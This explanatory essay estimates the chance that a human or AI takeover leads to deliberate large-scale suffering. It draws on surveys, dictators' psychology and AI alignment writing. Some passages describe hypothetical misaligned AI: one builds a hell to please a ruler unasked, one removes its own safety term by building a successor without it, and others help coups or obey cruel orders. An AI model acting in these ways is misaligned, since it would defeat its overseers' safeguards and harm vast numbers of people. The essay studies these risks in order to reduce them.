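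The measure r presupposes that pleasures and pains belong on one scale. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends a version of this idea called dimensionalism, which holds that pleasures and pains are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. It acknowledges that some intuitions support this view and others count against it.

Suffering-focused ethics gives priority to reducing suffering, and some of its supporters deny that happiness can make up for suffering at all. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* argues that an absence of happiness harms nobody, so failing to create happy people has no victim. Giving happiness and suffering equal weight implies that torturing some beings for the pleasure of others could be right in theory if the pleasure was great enough.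 It would also mean overruling victims who say that nothing could compensate for their suffering.

The usual objection is that evolution biased people against suffering, so their intuitions about its weight are unreliable. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that evolution also gave people a strong urge to go on existing in almost any circumstances, which could bias them towards believing that happiness makes up for suffering. This weakens the objection but doesn't support any particular w.

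The strictest suffering-focused views leave K undefined. The Center for Reducing Suffering expects a vast future to contain a lot of extreme suffering even if humanity avoids the worst risks. If no amount of happiness can outweigh this, even an "ordinary good future" is worse than extinction and cannot be worth +1. A large but finite K requires a more moderate view, on which it takes a large amount of happiness to outweigh extreme suffering.

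On other views, we should not add up benefits and harms across people. In a simple version, we compare the strongest complaint anyone would have under each option, so a trillion small pleasures cannot outweigh one person's torment. This makes f nearly irrelevant, because a single victim may be enough to condemn a future, and a galaxy of victims is not much worse than one. People who hold such a view could care intensely about a cruel outcome without thinking it gets worse as the future gets larger. They would also have to consider the complaints of the billions of people extinction would kill.

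Someone who gives equal credence to the three views in the table above might average them, but the result depends on how they put the views on a common scale. If they fix extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, as the table does, the averages give a K of about 6,250 and a best future only 1.9 times as good as an ordinary one. If they instead fix common-sense utopia at 1, K is about 7,500 and the best future is over 3,300 times as good as an ordinary one. The good tail is negligible compared with the bad tail on the first scale and nearly half as large on the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choice of which outcomes to fix arbitrary.

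### What people say when asked

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked American volunteers recruited online to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with a feeling like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with a feeling like torture. In the first study, which counted answers from 474 participants, some said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The others judged the happy and unhappy shares of a lifetime instead. Both groups' answers were close to 75%.

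A second study, with 356 participants, varied the intensity of the feelings and placed them on a scale from −100 to +100. In a third, with 278, the researchers described mild feelings and stated that the happiness and suffering were exactly equally intense. Since the break-even share of suffering is 1/(1 + r), each average answer implies a value of r:

| Feelings compared | Average share who must be happy | Implied r |
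|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering, first study | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering, second study | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild feelings of equal intensity | 61.8% | 1.6 |

These participants weighed suffering only slightly more heavily than happiness. With an r between 1.6 and 4.5, K could not exceed 4.5, and a 1% tail would barely affect the choice to centralize. When the researchers specified equal intensity, the most common answer was 51%, the lowest whole percentage that makes the world better than nothing if happiness and suffering count equally.

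However, there are good reasons not to estimate K from this table. In the second study, mild happiness was +1 and extreme suffering was −100. With those values, about 99% of people would have to be happy for happiness to outweigh suffering, but the average answer was 82%. With the intensities reversed, about 1% would have been enough, but participants asked for 62%. They responded to intensity in the right direction, but far too weakly for their answers to measure it.

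Average percentages also hide people with extreme views. If 99 people answer 75% and one answers 99.9%, the average percentage is only about 75.2%, but the average r rises from 3 to about 13 because that one person's r is 999.

The wording matters even more. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2001 pilot study in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people about pressing a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give others similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused the initial offer of ten minutes of pleasure. The lowest offer anyone would accept was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said no number of people would be enough. These answers imply an r of 800 or more, but they may reflect reluctance to hurt someone rather than a judgment about which world is better.

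### The value of extinction

K also depends on how bad extinction is, since extinction is the zero point of the scale. Suppose a cruel outcome is 100 times as far below an empty universe as an ordinary good future is above it. If extinction is exactly as bad as an empty universe, K is 100.

Someone might value extinction below zero because it kills everyone alive and ends everything they were working towards. If they think this harm is as large as the whole value of a good future, extinction is worth −1. The cruel outcome is then 99 units below extinction and the good future is 2 units above it, so K, the ratio of these distances, falls to 49.5. The loss from an AI takeover that killed everyone, compared with a good future, would also double, which strengthens the case for preventing one.

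Extinction might instead be better than an empty universe, if AI systems with worthwhile lives replaced humanity. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't count this as extinction, since they use the term only when no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. If such a replacement were half as good as an ordinary good future, K measured from that outcome would be about 201.

The largest change comes from the view that creating happy people has no value in itself. On this view, a good future is better than extinction only because it benefits people who already exist. If this shrinks its advantage over extinction to a hundredth, K rises from 100 to 10,000. Philosophers use the term "the asymmetry" for this view combined with the belief that creating unhappy people is bad.

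The public doesn't seem to share that view. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint. The researchers also cite a study by the economist Dean Spears, in which nearly 75% of participants thought a future child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to a couple's decision to have it. Only 15% thought that suffering alone was.

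A very large K can also make extinction preferable to survival. Under the running example's probabilities, the expected value of the future with separate projects is negative when K exceeds about 1,460. Someone who accepts those probabilities and a K of 10,000 must prefer extinction to the future they expect, whichever way AI development goes. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that views that limit how good outcomes can be, but not how bad, can easily have this consequence. Anyone who finds it unacceptable has a reason to lower their estimate of K or of the probability of cruelty.

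### How much of the world a tyrant would torment

A ruler's cruelty might stay local. Grudges are usually against particular people, and a sadist may want to watch. Tormenting people in distant star systems would bring such a ruler no satisfaction, so they could live well. Suppose a vengeful ruler tortures 1,000 enemies forever in a world of a hundred billion people where everyone else flourishes. If each person uses the same resources, f is one in a hundred million, and the world is worse than extinction only if r is above roughly a hundred million. Even with one hell for every hundred prosperous societies of the same size, r would have to be over 100.

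This is less reassuring if the ruler acts on an ideology. A belief that heretics or sinners deserve to suffer applies to all of them, including those the ruler never sees. Distance protected people in the remote provinces of past empires, but obedient AI systems could enforce the doctrine anywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the first wave of space settlement will claim essentially all the resources that humanity can ever reach, and that a tiny number of people might end up controlling them. A ruler in power then could also set the rules for distant regions before anyone lived there.

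The argument that cruelty stays local also relies on distant happiness making up for it. This fails on some views that add up goods and bads separately and limit how much the goods can count. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a version that treats goods and bads alike, on which a common-sense utopia around one star already achieves at least half of all possible good. One star system's worth of misery is then bad enough to cancel at least half of the good that all the other stars could ever contribute. If badness has no limit, a large enough local hell could outweigh every other star. (Limits on value can also serve as a rule for making decisions, which is a separate proposal.)

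Under the simpler assumption that value is proportional to resources, an ideology produces a large K only if it condemns many people. With r at 1,000, the world would have a value of +0.99999 if the vengeful ruler had 1,000 victims, and −19.02 if a doctrine condemned 2% of people everywhere to permanent torment. K would reach 187 only if a doctrine condemned almost a fifth of everyone, or if a ruler created new minds in order to punish them.

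## How likely a human autocrat is to choose large-scale cruelty

The running example used an invented figure of 1% for s_h, the chance that a human takeover has a cruel outcome. Breaking s_h into steps shows what someone has to believe to pick 1% or any other figure.

A cruel outcome requires a ruler who wants other people to suffer, whether for pleasure or because they seem to deserve it. That wish has to last after the ruler's power is secure and goods are abundant, and it has to extend far beyond the ruler's personal enemies. The ruler must also face no effective resistance, including from advisers, successors or AI systems that refuse to take part. Terror that a ruler uses only to stay in power also makes a takeover worse, but v_h accounts for that harm, not s_h.

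The values in this table are invented:

| Step | Ruler who enjoys suffering | Ruler who thinks it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rulers with this motive | 10% | 10% |
| The wish survives security and abundance | 60% | 35% |
| It reaches far beyond personal enemies | 10% | 40% |
| Nobody and nothing stops it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a cruel outcome | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Sadism and conviction have separate columns because they are likely to fail at different steps. A sadist may go on enjoying cruelty after every rival is gone, while someone who punishes out of conviction may lose interest once the enemy is beaten. But a ruler acting out of conviction is more likely than a sadist to target distant strangers. If no ruler has both motives, the results add up to an s_h of 1%.

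Changing one value can change s_h substantially. If life extension and loyal AI systems raised the probability of the last step from 50% to 90%, s_h would rise to 1.8%. If the conviction reached far beyond personal enemies in 10% of cases instead of 40%, s_h would fall to just under 0.5%.

Each percentage must also be conditional on the steps above it having happened. Suppose that 20% of rulers have a cruel motive. One in ten of these rulers is extreme and has a 90% chance of passing each of the three remaining steps, while the rest have a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 18%, and multiplying 20% by 18% three times gives an s_h of 0.12%. The correct figure is about 1.5%, nearly 13 times higher, because the rulers who pass one step are disproportionately the extreme ones, who will probably pass the next one too.

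### Sadism and the other dark traits

Psychologists study cruelty mostly through personality traits called dark traits. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four of them. Machiavellians manipulate and deceive others for their own ends, narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. Spite and vengefulness are closely related to these four. People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others, which led Moshagen and colleagues (2018) to propose a single "dark factor" behind them all, comparable to general intelligence.

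Among the dark traits, only sadism, spite and vengefulness involve wanting someone to be harmed. Psychopaths are less restrained from cruelty because they are indifferent to others, but indifference doesn't give them a reason to be cruel. Narcissists mainly want admiration. The share of people with strong dark traits is therefore probably larger than the share with the motive that s_h requires.

Estimates of how common these traits are depend heavily on the definition. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples covering 11,497 adults and estimated that about 4.5% had psychopathy, with a margin of error from 1.6% to 7.9%. The figure falls to 1.2% when only studies using the best-known clinical checklist, which gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, are counted. Trull and colleagues (2010) found narcissistic personality disorder in 6.2% of 43,093 American adults, but in only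 1.0% if every symptom had to cause distress or interfere with daily life. This stricter test excludes contented narcissists with successful careers, who might be more dangerous candidates for power.

Questionnaires come closer to measuring the motive. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, nearly 17% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. The statement doesn't specify who these people are or what they have done, so someone thinking of a man who abused them could agree without being a sadist. More than two million people have taken a test of the dark factor on a public website, and about 3% of them had average scores at least as high as someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one. The test-takers chose to take part, so they may not resemble the general population.

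None of these measures would be reliable for someone seeking power. Most are interviews or questionnaires, and Althaus and Baumann point out that a clever person can lie. The clinical checklist for psychopathy also combines a group of traits that includes cruelty, grandiosity and a lack of guilt with another that includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. People with only the first group are probably the most dangerous, because they can plan and keep their temper. They are also less likely to end up in the prisons and clinics where researchers find many of their subjects.

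Acquaintances can be fooled too. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Harry Truman thought after meeting Stalin that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that candidates cannot manipulate, perhaps using brain imaging, but no such test exists.

### Who seizes power

Althaus and Baumann think people with dark traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people are often obsessed with power, and ruthlessness can help them get it. Ruthlessness probably helps most during revolutions and other upheavals, when anyone who hesitates to betray or murder a rival is likely to lose. Davidson made a similar assumption when he compared human and AI takeovers.

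How often an autocrat would have very strong dark traits depends on how much more likely people with those traits are to seize the world. If 3% of people have them and are five times as likely as anyone else to seize the world, they would make up about 13% of those who succeed. If they were twenty times as likely, they would make up 38%. These multipliers are invented, and studies of chief executives or elected politicians can't supply the right one, because seizing the world is a different kind of achievement.

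AI could also make the advantage smaller. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus later wrote with several co-authors, concedes that AI might allow coups with little bloodshed. People who would never order a massacre might then be willing to attempt a coup. Cruel people might be only somewhat more likely than others to try, although the consequences would be far worse if they succeeded.

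### What the historical dictators can show

Althaus and Baumann argue that sadists can reach the top of a large state, citing Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and the executions filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched the film over and over. Althaus and Baumann also list other dictators with clear dark traits, including Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Nicolae Ceaușescu, Kim Il-sung and his son Kim Jong-il.

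These cases prove that it can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because a list of notorious tyrants leaves out all other autocrats. If 10 of 200 autocrats were sadists and only those 10 became infamous, every tyrant on the list would be a sadist, even though only 5% of autocrats were. Althaus and Baumann name autocratic rulers who did comparatively little harm or considerable good, such as Lee Kuan Yew, Atatürk and Marcus Aurelius. They also warn that historians may look harder for signs of a dark personality in leaders known to have caused great harm.

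It is also hard to tell how much of the harm came from the rulers' personalities, because political collapse and violent ideologies contributed to the same atrocities. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideologies may have mattered more than personality. They argue that leaders still made a difference, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared Stalin's Marxist-Leninist ideology but caused much less harm.

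Power may also make people crueller. That would weaken the case for blaming atrocities on the dictators' original characters, but it is no reason to lower s_h, which covers rulers who became cruel after taking power as well as those who already were. If power corrupts, even someone who seemed decent beforehand carries some risk.

The cases are least informative about the later steps. These dictators all faced foreign rivals and needed the cooperation of millions of people. None was ever secure enough to do without terror, so we don't know what any of them would have done if he hadn't needed it.

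### The belief that wrongdoers deserve endless suffering

Retributivism is the belief that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. Most people hold partly retributive views about punishment, but they want to punish relatively few people, and only up to a limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism can remove both restrictions. It defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence.

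The essay roughly estimates, mainly from polls about support for ideological violence, that between 500 million and a billion people hold such views. It attributes 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69% of the total, to ideologically fanatical actors. But most of those actors wanted their enemies dead or gone, so the death toll is weak evidence about the desire to make enemies suffer forever.

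Christianity and Islam both have doctrines of endless punishment, but in both, only God may inflict it. No serious theologian appears to have proposed that humans should build a hell, and most would probably call the idea blasphemous. Many Christians believe that everyone will eventually be saved, or that the damned cease to exist.

The worry is that a ruler might misread the doctrine and have the technology to act on it. People have tried to make prophecies come true before. The Islamic State wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a Syrian town with little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. The essay also includes the possibility of an AI so eager to please a devout ruler that it builds the hell the ruler believes in, without being told to. The steps above leave out this possibility, in which a cruel outcome doesn't depend on the ruler choosing cruelty.

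### The survey on eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of how many people hold such views. The participants, 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that "if hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing", people "should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the participant would, if possible, create a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and the third was that the world should have such a system.

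Two further questions tested whether people meant it. Participants chose how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain, with eleven options from "Not at all" to "Forever". They also used a slider to show what share of humanity they thought deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers counted a person's answers as "consistent and concerning" only if the person rated their agreement with a statement at least 5 out of 7, picked "Forever", and set the slider to 1% or more.

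The researchers kept 1,084 of the 3,082 participants. Those who remained had passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, and given a plausible age. The researchers also removed anyone whose answers were too inconsistent, which meant that the share of people they said deserve extremely happy lives and the share they said deserve endless pain added up to more than 110%.

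| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These are the lowest and highest national shares of consistent and concerning answers. In China, the share was 16% to 19%, depending on the statement. Most of the Chinese participants were atheists or agnostics, so religious belief in hell cannot fully explain the answers. Wanting to create hell was also moderately correlated with sadism (0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and somewhat more strongly with several signs of ideological fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

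More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the share at 7% or higher.

### Problems with the survey

The samples were not representative of the six countries. The researchers recruited the British and American participants in the main results through one online platform and the other participants through another, which attracts different people. In the American sample from the first platform, 39% called themselves atheist or agnostic. In an American sample from the second, about 14% did, which is much closer to the national figure. Some of the differences between countries may therefore be due to the platforms. Translation could also have changed the meaning of the questions, although the researchers used professional translators.

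Careless answers are a bigger problem. Before the consistency test, 51–57% of participants in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed with creating hell, compared with 18–20% in Britain and America. In Pakistan, 51% agreed, 25% both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants had passed the earlier filters, and the researchers call this sample their least reliable.

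One reader of the results suspected a mistake because a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal pain. The researchers replied that this figure came from almost the whole sample before filtering, and that after filtering, the top quarter of Chinese answers started at 10%. The reader answered that such a large drop suggests the Chinese participants were less careful on average, so the filtered Chinese data may still be noisier than the British and American data.

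Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, replied that the main measure was designed so that people clicking at random would rarely qualify. A simple calculation suggests that about 4% of them would. A random clicker has a 3-in-7 chance of agreeing with a statement and a 1-in-11 chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost always put the slider at 1% or more. That 4% is well below the reported shares, though not negligible compared with 11%.

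Harris added that the shares hardly changed when the researchers dropped all the filters. This is only limited reassurance, because many of the excluded people must have given extreme answers, and the result cannot show whether they meant them. If the excluded two-thirds had been clicking at random, including them would have lowered a share of 12% to about 7%. A stricter set of filters, which left 748 participants, produced slightly less punitive results.

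The wording also allows milder readings. Someone might support hell in the hope that fear of it would prevent crime. The researchers also suspect that some people rushed through the questions and treated them as a chance to condemn evil.

### From a survey answer to a ruler's decision

Even a sincere answer is weak evidence of what someone with power would do. Agreeing with a statement takes a second and hurts nobody. The participants didn't have to name a victim, watch the pain or decide each year whether it should continue. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists he would never want to carry it out. Many participants who endorsed eternal pain may feel the same way.

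The researchers counter that people usually have to overcome an aversion to hurting someone before they act on a cruel wish, but a sufficiently powerful AI could carry out a wish as soon as its owner expressed it. The crew of the *Enola Gay* probably couldn't have killed the people of Hiroshima by hand, but they could drop a bomb on them. If giving an order becomes as easy and abstract as answering a survey, survey answers become better evidence of what people would order. They would still be poor evidence of whether someone would let the torment continue after learning what it was like.

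The stepwise estimate depends on how many people both hold the belief and would act on it. If 12% of people endorse eternal punishment and one in twenty of them would impose it if they could, such people make up 0.6% of the population. For them to make up 10% of rulers, as the table assumes, they would have to be about 18 times as likely as others to seize control of the world. This is possible, since ideological fanatics have often led coups and revolutions, but it is a strong assumption. If they were only three times as likely, they would make up about 2% of rulers, and the chance of a cruel outcome by this route would fall from 0.7% to about 0.13%.

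### Whether the wish survives victory

Much of the cruelty in past dictatorships was a means to power. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to invented treason, which helped justify the purges and frightened everyone else. A ruler whose AI systems could detect every plot and put down every revolt would get nothing from such confessions. This is a good reason to expect most autocrats to become less cruel once they were safe, or at least to have no use for permanent torment.

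The argument doesn't apply to people who value suffering for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that the cruelty in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison often seemed to go beyond what deterrence or interrogation required. Some of that excess may have come from guards and officials rather than the rulers. But if the rulers wanted part of it, being secure in power would not have ended that part.

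Some rulers might also never feel secure. A paranoid ruler would keep suspecting plots long after real ones had become impossible, and might use terror to stop them. The psychiatrist Otto Kernberg used the term "malignant narcissism" for a combination of narcissism, antisocial behaviour, paranoia and a sadism that the person sees nothing wrong with. A ruler with this combination of traits would have enjoyment of cruelty as a second motive for terror.

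Abundance could make the outcome better or worse. A ruler who controlled the resources of many star systems would need only a small fraction of them to act on a faint wish for cruelty, or to give everyone a good life out of slight goodwill. The outcome would therefore depend more on what the ruler wanted and less on the resources available.

An ideology might also become harsher after it wins. In a "purity spiral", members of a movement compete to prove their commitment, as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror. Someone who proposes execution when others want eternal torture looks like a traitor, and once the original enemies are gone, the movement finds new ones. This requires people who need one another's approval, so a small ruling group might be vulnerable to it, but a single ruler with obedient AI systems wouldn't need anyone's approval.

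### Changes of heart and the wish for admirers

Rulers can change their minds if they grow bored with revenge, lose their faith or come to pity their victims. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* states that many ideological fanatics can reform. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser could also learn more about the world than any past dictator, and so might discover the errors behind a cruel doctrine.

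According to the essay, learning more may not be enough to turn an autocrat away from cruelty. In its example, the leader of a theocracy gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after decades of overseeing torture and executions. To accept the truth, he would have to admit that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his wellbeing might spare him that admission and change the world to fit his beliefs instead. Asking the AI to serve the values he would hold after careful reflection may not help either, since the person he wishes to be might be more devout rather than more open-minded.

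Yudkowsky once suggested that a terrorist group capable of building an aligned superintelligence would probably have learned enough humility in the process not to simply impose its commandments. But according to the essay, such a group could steal the technology without learning that humility.

Sadists' cruelty does not depend on a doctrine they could abandon. Althaus and Baumann report that dark personality traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and have no established treatment.

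Over a very long reign, even rare changes of heart would matter. Suppose a cruel ruler has a 5% chance of relenting in any century, while a ruler who isn't cruel has a 0.1% chance of becoming cruel. About 60% of the rulers who began cruel would never have relented after 1,000 years, but fewer than 1% after 10,000 years. In the long run, a ruler would be cruel about 2% of the time, no matter how he began.

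This changes if rulers can make their current values and character permanent by ordering their AI systems to enforce today's commands whatever anyone later thinks. Ideological fanatics seem especially likely to give such an order, because they are certain they are right and regard doubt as a moral failing. A less certain ruler would have more reason to let those commands be changed later.

The wish for admiration is a further reason to expect restraint. Dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao spent enormous resources on personality cults, and a narcissist wants a living audience that is well enough to cheer. But a ruler can have some people tortured while others admire him, as all three did, so the wish for an audience limits how much of the population he would torment but doesn't rule out torment. An AI could also simulate praise, though a ruler who wanted real admiration might not be satisfied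 with that.

### How many people would suffer

How widespread cruelty must be to make a world worse than extinction depends on *r*, the badness of the worst suffering relative to ordinary happiness. Assuming everyone uses the same resources, a doctrine that condemned 7% of humanity would make an otherwise flourishing world worse than extinction if *r* is 1,000 but not if *r* is 10. A quarter of the survey's participants reached or exceeded that 7% level.

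Someone who thinks that suffering weighs only slightly more than happiness should therefore lower s_h as well as K. The table uses a 10% chance that a sadist's cruelty would reach far enough. That would be much too high for anyone with an r of 10, unless the sadist also made most other people's lives miserable or created large numbers of new victims.

### Whether anyone could stop or reverse it

A cruel outcome has to last to be worse than extinction. If a tyrant torments millions for a century and a good civilization then flourishes for a billion years, that century is a catastrophe for the victims, but the future as a whole can still be far better than extinction.

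Death has been the most dependable limit on tyrants. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The Soviet Union under Khrushchev and China after Mao remained dictatorships but were much less deadly. Succession doesn't always help, though. Kim Jong-il inherited North Korea from his father, and both are on Althaus and Baumann's list of dictators with strong dark traits.

Advanced technology might remove this limit. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superintelligence and mind uploading, which would copy a person's brain onto a computer, where it could run indefinitely. Medical life extension could have a similar effect. Neither technology exists, and a ruler might die before AI systems could develop them. But AI systems could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, and there might then be no successor with the power to change anything.

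Revolt would also be harder. Political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns have brought down many regimes, but according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian ones. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. After a human takeover of the whole world, no foreign armies would remain, and AI surveillance could expose a conspiracy while it still had only a few members.

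Still, a permanent regime would need an extremely low risk of collapse. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has come close to being that stable, so a high estimate for the last step depends on AI making regimes far more stable than anything has before.

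The people and AI systems around the ruler might prevent the cruelty from starting. If a small group shares power, one member with a conscience could object, and the others might agree because they never wanted cruelty. AI systems might refuse to build or run a system of torment, but this is less likely after a takeover, because a ruler who used AI to seize the world must already have had systems that would follow very harmful orders. An AI could in principle help with a coup and still refuse to torture anyone, but the ruler could then retrain or replace it. Screening leaders and building institutional safeguards could keep someone inclined to cruelty from gaining control in the first place.

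Large-scale cruelty also doesn't require control of the whole world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a future where many powers coexist and ideological fanatics permanently hold a small part of the universe, perhaps 1%. Other powers might leave them alone because they would lose too much by attacking, or out of respect for the fanatics' independence. The simple model leaves out this possibility because it treats every future without a takeover as good.

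### How far the estimate can move

Someone can accept all of this evidence and still arrive at very different values of s_h. These two sets of invented numbers combine both motives:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler wants others to suffer | 5% | 50% |
| The wish survives security and abundance | 20% | 70% |
| It reaches far beyond personal enemies | 10% | 50% |
| Nobody and nothing stops it | 20% | 80% |
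| s_h | 0.02% | 14% |

The high estimate is 700 times the low one, although no single step differs by more than a factor of ten. The low column suits someone who thinks that most tyrants are cruel only because they are afraid, and that the others would eventually die or have a change of heart. Defending the high column requires believing that seizing the world strongly favours cruel people and that AI would then make their rule close to permanent. The survey and the historical cases mainly concern motive, so they do little to settle disagreement about the other steps.

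In the running example, with s_a still at 0.1%, centralizing is the better choice at every K under the low estimate, but the worse choice at any K above about 10 under the high estimate. The dividing line between these results is an s_h of 0.2%, twice s_a.

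## How likely a misaligned AI is to cause suffering on purpose

In the running example, s_a, the chance that an AI takeover has a cruel outcome, is 0.1%, a tenth of the figure for a human takeover. The usual reason for a low figure is that most of the wrong goals an AI could have would leave it indifferent to people. It would want people to suffer only if their suffering were part of its goal. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example, might kill everyone to get their resources, but it would gain nothing by keeping them alive in pain.

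A misaligned AI that isn't trying to cause suffering might still cause it incidentally, for example among its workers or in its simulations. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that an AI with the goal of making ever more paperclips would have a reason to limit both, because they use up material that could become paperclips. He worries more about an AI whose goal is easily met, such as protecting a single paperclip, because it could use almost all its resources for simulations and precautions.

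Suffering of this kind doesn't change s_a, but it can still affect the choice because it lowers v_a, the value of a non-cruel AI takeover. If side effects lowered v_a from 0 to −10, the loss per AI takeover at K = 1,000 would rise from 2 to about 12, and the exchange rate would fall from 5.3 to about 0.9. A human ruler's projects could also cause such suffering, which would lower v_h.

In rough guesses published by Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of everyone alive to die after an AI takeover and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. Most of this risk comes from the takeover itself and from industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans. AI systems that actively want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, contribute only an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction. An AI could acquire such a motive because humans feature prominently in its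 training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably prefer something less specific than a particular fate for the humans now alive. Even if an AI had such a motive, he expects the outcome to be much less bad than a future optimized for suffering.

The argument from indifference is strongest if an AI's wrong goals have nothing to do with people. But developers try to give AI systems human values, and language models learn from human writing, so a system that has learned what people value probably knows what they dread too.

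### Keeping AI systems away from the worst outcomes

Let V be a complete description of human values, which ranks all possible futures from best to worst. An AI that pursues V aims for the best future, but an error that reverses one sign would make it pursue −V and aim for the worst. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that developers should therefore keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than extinction. An AI with a perfect copy of V violates this principle because V already specifies the outcomes people dread most, which would otherwise be hard to do. An enemy trying to extort the AI would also know exactly what to threaten.

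Yudkowsky considers a patch in which the developers add a second term, W, so that the AI pursues U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible outcome is for a piece of paper to have a certain meaningless string of characters written on it. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

The patch fails because an AI that is working correctly has a reason to remove it. Nobody would write that string on paper if W didn't single it out, so the surest way to prevent the event is to build a successor without W. The successor would still have V, so a later sign error would lead to the worst outcome. A better version of W would penalize something harmless that was going to happen anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. W would also need a low weight, or the AI would neglect V to prevent a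 harmless event.

Yudkowsky prefers to leave information about human values out of early AI systems. An early system could carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. It would not need a description of torture to avoid torturing people, because torture would be an unapproved side effect. Reversing its goal would not make it pursue anything worse than a universe full of paperclips. If people label examples to train such a system, they can give "dead" and "worse than dead" the same label. Yudkowsky concludes that early systems should not try to learn human values in general.

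He doesn't think developers can stay as far from extinction as they can from outcomes worse than extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. We accept the same closeness in calculators, where 34 is one sign away from −34. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller set of possibilities, and it is easier to stay far away from them.

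This advice is hard to follow with language models because their training text is full of descriptions of torture, and developers can't keep that knowledge out by declining to write it down. But a single flipped bit is unlikely to turn a language model into its opposite, because no line of its code contains V. It remains uncertain how easily a system that knows what people dread could come to pursue it.

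### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces suffering. Brian Tomasik discusses two examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. The first, SignFlip, is the AI that pursues −V. He calls it a toy example, since error-correcting memory would protect against cosmic rays flipping the sign and independent teams could check each other's work. But people do make this kind of mistake. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

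In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This AI doesn't want anyone to suffer, so the result would lower v_a but not count as a cruel outcome. Tomasik expects far less suffering than in SignFlip, and thinks the AI might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies. Distorted values might also produce something more absurd than painful. One reader of Redwood Research's notes expected crude simulations of humans who praise the AI around the clock.

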